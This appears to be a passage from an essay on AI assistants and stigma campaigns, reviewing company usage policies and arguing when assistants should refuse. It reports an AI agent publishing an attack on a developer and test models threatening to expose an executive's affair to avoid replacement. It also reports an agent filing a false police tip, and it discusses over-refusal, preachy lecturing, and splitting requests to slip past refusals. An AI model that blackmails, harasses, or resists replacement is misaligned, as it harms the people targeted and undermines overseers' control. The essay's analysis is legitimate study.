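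### When people know it is a machine

Nearly all these operations hide their use of AI, presumably because operators think that people care more about other people's opinions than about an AI's. Shambaugh's experience supports this view. When the 1,100-word attack appeared, he already knew that it came from an AI agent and not from an obsessive person who might want to hurt him physically. He wrote that he could handle a blog post, and found the agent's anger almost endearing. Someone who thought a human stalker had written it would have been much more distressed.

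Experiments also suggest that people worry less about what a computer thinks of them. In *It's only a computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had people answer personal questions from an animated interviewer. They told some that a computer controlled it and others that a person did. Those who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid of disclosing things about themselves, tried less hard to make a good impression, and showed sadness more openly.

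Adults seem able to resist a group of machines as well. In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues repeated Asch's line experiment with three small humanoid robots in place of his confederates. The adults conformed to a group of humans but not to the robots. Children aged seven to nine conformed to the robots. They scored 87 per cent alone and 75 per cent with the robots present, and 74 per cent of their wrong answers matched the robots' answers.

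People had no obvious reason to think the toy-like robots from 2018 knew anything, but they may respond differently to language models that argue well. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), Tianqi Song and colleagues had people discuss social issues with either one AI agent or several. Those who faced several agents reported more social pressure and moved further towards the agents' position, even though the researchers kept the content of the conversation constant. Some of this shift may have been informational influence, if people took the agents' agreement as evidence. It would be weak evidence, since agents that run on the same model are likely to share mistakes. But the reported pressure suggests that a machine's disapproval may also have some effect.

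None of these experiments involved serious stakes. The children had no reason to fear the robots, and nobody in the other studies could lose a friend. The experiments measured how people react to a machine's opinion, which is only a small part of what happened to Shambaugh. His attacker wrote openly as an AI, and some readers took its side anyway. An accusation can damage someone's reputation if people believe or repeat it, whatever they think of its author. So labelling AI accounts would probably reduce the fear of a fake crowd, as long as people noticed the labels, but would help much less against a true and embarrassing fact that an AI had found.

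An accusation written by one AI can also influence how another AI judges a person. Shambaugh wondered what would happen if his next employer's HR department asked ChatGPT to review his application, and it found the agent's post and described him as a prejudiced hypocrite. When he asked several chatbots to research his situation, their safety filters often ended the conversation. That gives him some protection for now, but a company could use a model without such filters to rank hundreds of applicants. If the post lowered his rank, the company could reject him without anyone there having read the accusation.

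## What AI assistants should refuse, and what they should still help with

An AI company can stop its models from compiling files on critics, writing accusations or posing as a crowd, at least when people use the models through its own services. OpenAI and Anthropic publish usage policies that cover such requests, and customers who break these policies can lose access. Each company also trains its models on a longer document about how the models should behave.

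### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's longer document, the *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025), commits the company to not letting anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion", manipulation, or eroding participation in civic processes. OpenAI doesn't define the first phrase. A campaign to get Ruth dismissed and shunned for supporting a homeless shelter would seem to fit it, but so might an ordinary boycott of a shop. In practice, more specific rules have to settle most cases.

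The assistant should not engage in gratuitous abuse or harassment unless the user explicitly asks for it. A balding professor can ask for jokes about his hair, for example. Nobody can override the rule against demeaning people for characteristics such as race, religion or disability. OpenAI's examples of these characteristics don't include political opinion, so an insult about Ruth's views would come under the first rule, which users can override. But OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban threats, intimidation, harassment and defamation, whoever the target is.

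The *Model Spec* also forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group, though it allows a persuasive speech for a general audience. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a letter that plays on his neighbour John's insecurities to make him stop supporting the mayor. The assistant should decline and offer a persuasive letter that isn't aimed at anyone in particular. But this rule is about changing people's views. If the user wanted to frighten John into keeping quiet about his support for the mayor, John's view would stay the same, and only the rule against intimidation would clearly apply.

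OpenAI tells the assistant not to give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is online. The assistant can provide the phone number for a mayor's office but not her personal mobile number. It can also sort or summarise material that the user supplies, such as a directory of former students. The head of the analyst's department could therefore paste in the office chat without asking for any information he didn't already have. But OpenAI's usage policies ban classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, which should stop him.

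OpenAI has updated the *Model Spec* twice since then, in December 2025 and August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the main changes concerned teenage users and, in August, how assistants should handle false premises. The summaries mention no change to the rules on harassment, privacy or political manipulation.

### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) banned shaming individuals, coordinating harassment and scoring people's trustworthiness. All three bans are still in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on 12 November. The scoring ban now applies to ratings of people's trustworthiness or social behaviour made "without notification or their consent". An employer could read this as allowing it to rank staff if it tells them, although telling them would do little on its own to protect their speech.

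The current policy also prohibits unmasking anonymous people or compiling files on individuals to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company had found state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. The company had already banned this, but the restrictions were scattered across several sections. A new section on deceptive campaigns covers synthetic consensus, in which fake personas mislead people about how widely others hold a view.

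Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, users who build or deploy AI agents are responsible for everything those agents do through browsers and other tools. Such a rule would make the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh responsible for the attack even if he never ordered it. The policy also requires agents that communicate directly with outside users to disclose that they are AI.

Anthropic and OpenAI both allow exceptions for governments, which can punish speech most severely. Anthropic may negotiate different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI can approve otherwise prohibited uses case by case, including for intelligence and law enforcement, although it says these customers must still follow its ban on mass domestic surveillance.

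### True statements and deception

A rule against falsehood would not protect Ruth from a neighbour who posts her genuine court record.

| Rule | Company | Does it cover a campaign that uses only true statements? |
|---|---|---|
| No harassment or intimidation | Both | Yes |
| No files on people in order to harass or harm them | Anthropic | Yes |
| No unauthorised profiling with private or sensitive information | OpenAI | Yes |
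| No scoring of people by social behaviour | Both, with an exception at Anthropic for notification or consent | Yes |
| No fake personas | Anthropic; OpenAI bans deceit and impersonation | Yes, because the deception is about who is speaking |
| No misleading information about a person | Anthropic | Only if it misleads people by leaving something out |
| No defamation | OpenAI | Usually not, since truth is a defence in many countries |

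The rules that cover true statements are harder to apply, because many of them depend on what the user intends. The assistant could produce the same summary of Ruth's court record for a landlord deciding whether to rent her a flat and for the neighbour who wants to use it to humiliate her.

### Whether models follow the rules

A published rule is a poor guide to how often a model will refuse. OpenAI acknowledges that the models in its products do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats it as partly a target. *SpecEval* (2025) found that nobody had systematically audited whether models follow their makers' guidelines, and introduced an automated way to do so. It breaks a company's guidelines into separate statements, generates requests that test each one, and has AI models judge the answers. In the main check, the company's own models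 judge whether its model follows the guidelines.

A developer whose model fails this check clearly has a problem. Passing is weaker evidence that the model follows the rule, because the model that answers and the model that judges may make the same mistakes. If both wrongly classify compiling a file on someone's old posts as ordinary research, the check will record that the model followed the rule.

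An overall score also can't show whether a model's mistakes are helping with harassment or refusing legitimate criticism. Suppose people send 10,000 requests for critical writing about a named person, and 100 of these are attempts at harassment.

| | Strict model | Lenient model |
|---|---|---|
| Harassing requests refused | 95 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Legitimate requests refused | 495 of 9,900 (5%) | About 50 of 9,900 (0.5%) |
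| Share of all refusals that are mistakes | 84% | 38% |

The strict model prevents 15 more cases of harassment but refuses about 445 more people with something legitimate to say. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each case of harassment does and how easily the people refused can write the text themselves. These numbers are invented. To estimate the real ones, researchers would need harassing and legitimate requests on the same subjects, with the political sides swapped in half of them. Without the swap, a model that protected only one side's supporters could still get a good average score.

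### The argument for refusing

The case for refusing to help with stigma campaigns has four premises.

1. A stigma campaign can silence people whether or not their views are true.
2. Such campaigns need human effort, and the difficulty of getting it has limited them.
3. An AI assistant can supply that effort to anyone who asks.
4. People with a fair complaint or a good argument can usually pursue it without such a campaign.

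If all four are true, an AI assistant that helps with these campaigns makes it easier to suppress true views, and refusing to help would do little to hinder honest critics.

The first premise requires only that stigma respond to truth less reliably than open argument does. The neighbour's disclosure about Ruth meets this condition, since her eviction would embarrass her equally whether the shelter was a good idea or a terrible one.

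In Axelrod's simulation, the norm tended to collapse when players lost points for punishing rule-breakers, which gives some support to the second premise. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about illegitimate seizures of power. These have traditionally needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI could remove that check by doing their work, which is one reason Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures. Shaming campaigns are far less serious, but they also depend on people who can refuse to take part.

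This check has never been very reliable. A state can pay hundreds of operators, and social media had made joining a pile-on almost effortless before language models could write one. The premise is strongest for a private person with a grudge and no followers. The neighbour would have had trouble persuading forty real residents to threaten Ruth, and some of them might have warned her.

The third premise is that a model that writes a smear for one user will do the same for everyone who sends a similar request, whereas a ghostwriter who agrees to write one helps a single client. If one in 10,000 of a service's 100 million users wanted a campaign that would otherwise take 20 helpers, the model would replace 200,000 people, each of whom might have refused. It therefore makes sense to judge the company's choice as a policy, by its effects across everyone likely to make the request.

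The fourth premise is only usually true, and its exceptions lead to the strongest objection.

### Objections

Holding people accountable often requires exposing them. Suppose a nurse discovers that a surgeon has invented his results and reports him, but the hospital does nothing. Publishing her evidence would shame him and might end his career, but patients need to know. An assistant that refused to help with anything that might damage a reputation would mostly protect people who already have lawyers and press officers.

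Refusal therefore has to be narrower than that. The nurse's evidence is about how the surgeon did his job, and he could answer it by producing his data. She isn't trying to stop him from expressing an opinion. The company rules leave some room for this kind of work. Anthropic exempts journalism from its ban on surveillance and compiling files, unless someone uses it for the purposes the ban covers. A nurse with a blog may not think of herself as a journalist, so an assistant should consider what she is doing rather than her job title.

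Another objection is that an assistant takes sides by refusing. When it declines to help shame someone for a racist remark, the people he insulted bear the consequences. Munger's experiment on Twitter also showed that public disapproval can reduce abuse. An assistant can partly answer this objection by helping to write a rebuke explaining what was wrong with the remark, while declining to find the man's employer. It can also apply the same rule to every opinion. If it would refuse to compile a file on an opponent of immigration, it should refuse to compile one on a supporter.

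The rule can have unequal effects even when an assistant applies it evenly. A movement with a friendly newspaper and thousands of volunteers can run a shaming campaign without AI, while a small group may not be able to. Refusing to help either preserves the larger movement's advantage. This is a drawback of refusal, but helping both would not obviously remove that advantage, since the larger movement could use the assistant too.

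An assistant can also take sides by refusing too much. OpenAI treats refusal to discuss a polarising subject as an agenda in itself, and tells the assistant not to avoid topics in ways that could "shut out some viewpoints from public life" if repeated at scale. An assistant that wouldn't state the case for an unpopular view would add to the stigma. The argument for refusal applies to helping punish people for their opinions, not to discussing those opinions.

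The last objection is that refusal is pointless, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. Refusal is unlikely to stop an organisation with staff, money and time.

Refusal may do more to stop people who act on impulse than people who are determined. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant for help with a campaign against a neighbour, and 700 give up when it declines, while the other 300 find another tool. Nobody knows what proportion would really give up, and it will probably fall as open models become easier to use. Refusal will then protect fewer people, but honest users will still lose little if the assistant refuses only a narrow set of requests.

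### A test for requests

An assistant needs some way to tell a harsh but fair criticism from a punishment. Six questions cover most of what matters:

- **Role.** Does the text concern what someone did with public power or in a job others rely on, or does it concern a private person's life and opinions?
- **Accuracy.** Can the user support the factual claims, and does the text present guesses as guesses?
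- **Proportion.** Would the likely consequences fit what the person did?
- **Authenticity.** Do the apparent speakers exist, and is each of them really saying this?
- **Scale.** Is this one person's contribution, or a way to produce hundreds?
- **Aim.** Is the text meant to answer a view, or to make it costly to hold?

A knowingly false accusation or an invented speaker is enough to justify refusal, whatever the answers to the other questions. The assistant has to weigh those other questions together. Sending many messages, for instance, is harmless when a newsletter goes to 50,000 subscribers, but matters a great deal when all the messages go to one person.

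The user's aim is the most important question for stigma and the hardest to answer. Asking doesn't help much, since a user who wants to hurt someone can lie. OpenAI tells its models never to ask about intent to decide whether to refuse, and to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous. An assistant can still look at who will receive the text and what it asks them to do. If the neighbour writes to the local newspaper that the shelter is in the wrong place, Ruth can weaken his letter by showing that the place is suitable. If he writes to her employer, showing this won't help her, because the employer doesn't decide where the shelter goes.

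### Six requests

An assistant should help a user write a harsh review of a minister's policy, because the minister used public power and readers can compare the review with the policy. Neither the harsh language nor the chance that the minister will lose votes is a reason to refuse. The assistant can improve the review by checking its figures and pointing out the minister's best reply. If the user wants to add a paragraph about the minister's divorce, the assistant could suggest writing about another failure of the policy instead. OpenAI's ban on political campaigning might make this case harder if a party ordered the review for its leaflets. However, the *Model Spec* accepts a request for a speech in favour of a candidate, so the boundary between persuasion and campaigning is not very clear.

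The assistant should also help with **a documented complaint to a regulator**, even though it could cost someone a licence, because a regulator can ask for evidence and hear the other side before it punishes anyone. The assistant can put events in order, separate what the user saw from what they suspect, and remove irrelevant private details. But people can abuse official channels too. Operators linked to China reported using complaints to get a dissident's account restricted. If the user asked for the same complaint in fifty invented names, the assistant should refuse and offer to strengthen the one genuine complaint.

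When a user asks why a view is taboo, the assistant should answer fully, because the request doesn't target anyone. The answer should explain who objects to the view, what they fear, what its supporters say, and how strong the evidence is. It should also treat whether the view is punished and whether it is true as separate questions, because the answer to one doesn't settle the other. If the assistant refused, the user might conclude that even asking was shameful. If a full answer would include something dangerous, such as instructions for violence, the assistant can leave that part out and still explain the history and the arguments.

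Suppose Ruth's neighbour asks an assistant to collect everything embarrassing Ruth has posted in the last ten years, to send to her employer. The assistant should refuse, even if every post is genuine and public, because Ruth holds no public office, the posts have nothing to do with her work, and her employer can do little with the file except punish her. The assistant could instead offer to help the neighbour respond to what Ruth has said about the shelter.

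The answer would change if the user had found a specific post that was relevant to the person's job. A parent who discovers that a childminder has threatened to hurt children should be able to get help reporting that post to the agency that employs her. The report should include the post, its date and any context that might change its meaning, but not the childminder's views on immigration or her posts from nine other years.

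An assistant should refuse to write two hundred posts for publication under the names of invented people presented as real, even if every statement in the posts is true and most of the public agrees. Readers would count the posts as two hundred separate opinions when there is only one. The assistant could help the user write one good post under their own name, draft a petition for real supporters to sign, or design a survey to find out how many people agree. It could also write the two hundred posts for clearly labelled fiction, or for a closed experiment in which researchers test whether software can detect fake posts.

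If the head of the analyst's department asks the assistant to read the office chat and rank employees by their loyalty to the product, the assistant should refuse. An accurate ranking might do more damage than an inaccurate one, because it would identify the people who knew about the problem. Asking employees for consent would not help much, because those who refused would look disloyal. The European Union's ban on social scoring might also apply if the ranking led to unjustified treatment.

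The manager may have a good reason to want to know what his staff think. The assistant could design an anonymous survey that reports only totals and gives no figures for groups smaller than ten. For a very sensitive question in a large company, it could suggest a list experiment. With either method, he could learn how many people doubt the product without learning whom to punish, and he could then ask everyone for evidence.

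The test works less well when a user splits a request into pieces. Someone could ask for a summary of some posts in one conversation, a search for the poster's workplace in another and a formal letter in a third. Each request might look ordinary, so an assistant that sees only one may have no reason to refuse. OpenAI says that some misuse is hard to prevent through the model's behaviour because it depends on what people do with the text afterwards, and that it deals with such cases mainly at the level of the whole system. But this requires the company to monitor its users, which could make them more cautious about discussing unpopular opinions with an assistant.

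### When the assistant is the enforcer

An assistant can also put pressure on people without anyone asking it to, most mildly by lecturing them. Suppose the analyst asks for the best arguments against her company's diversity programme, and the assistant tells her to reflect on her privilege. She learns nothing about the programme and may hesitate to ask again. One such reply probably does little harm, since people seem to worry less about a computer's opinion of them than about a person's. But an assistant that lectures everyone who asks about a subject could discourage many people from exploring it.

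Both companies tell their models not to do this. OpenAI says that refusals should never be preachy. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the assistant should provide it instead of opening with ethical questions. When a user asks for racist jokes, the assistant should decline without a speech about treating everyone with kindness. Askell and colleagues likewise list unrequested moralising as one way Claude can be too cautious.

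An assistant can still voice disagreement. If the analyst asks whether her argument is good, the assistant should point out the flaws in it without commenting on what sort of person would make it.

Threatening to expose someone is a more serious form of pressure. In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies managed email for a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless he dropped the plan. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and the people were fictional, so the results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

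In the story, the threats relied on a true fact, so training a model to be honest would not be enough to prevent them. Anthropic has since reported that its newer models largely no longer make such threats in these tests. This is encouraging, but the scenario became famous, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

An assistant might also report people to the authorities. OpenAI forbids its models to enforce "laws or morality", and gives whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples. Askell and colleagues want Claude, at least for now, to rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, largely because its judgement isn't yet good enough. Either assistant could still help the nurse write her own report about the surgeon, since she knows the hospital, can check what she saw, and is accountable for the accusation.

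The companies themselves may report users. OpenAI monitors conversations automatically and, after human review, may refer cases to the police if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. That is much narrower than offensive opinions, but a user who has only heard that OpenAI sometimes calls the police may not know that, and may avoid asking about a subject that would never have led to a report.

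An agent could also contact the police by mistake. Suppose a company tests an agent on real websites, and the agent submits a false tip about an unsolved murder through a police form. If the police believed the tip, they might waste time or question someone innocent, even though the agent wasn't trying to punish anyone for an opinion.

An agent that can fill in a police form can also fill in an employer's complaint form, and many employers have less practice than the police at recognising false accusations. Requiring a person to approve any report about a named individual would delay legitimate complaints only slightly and give someone a chance to notice false ones.
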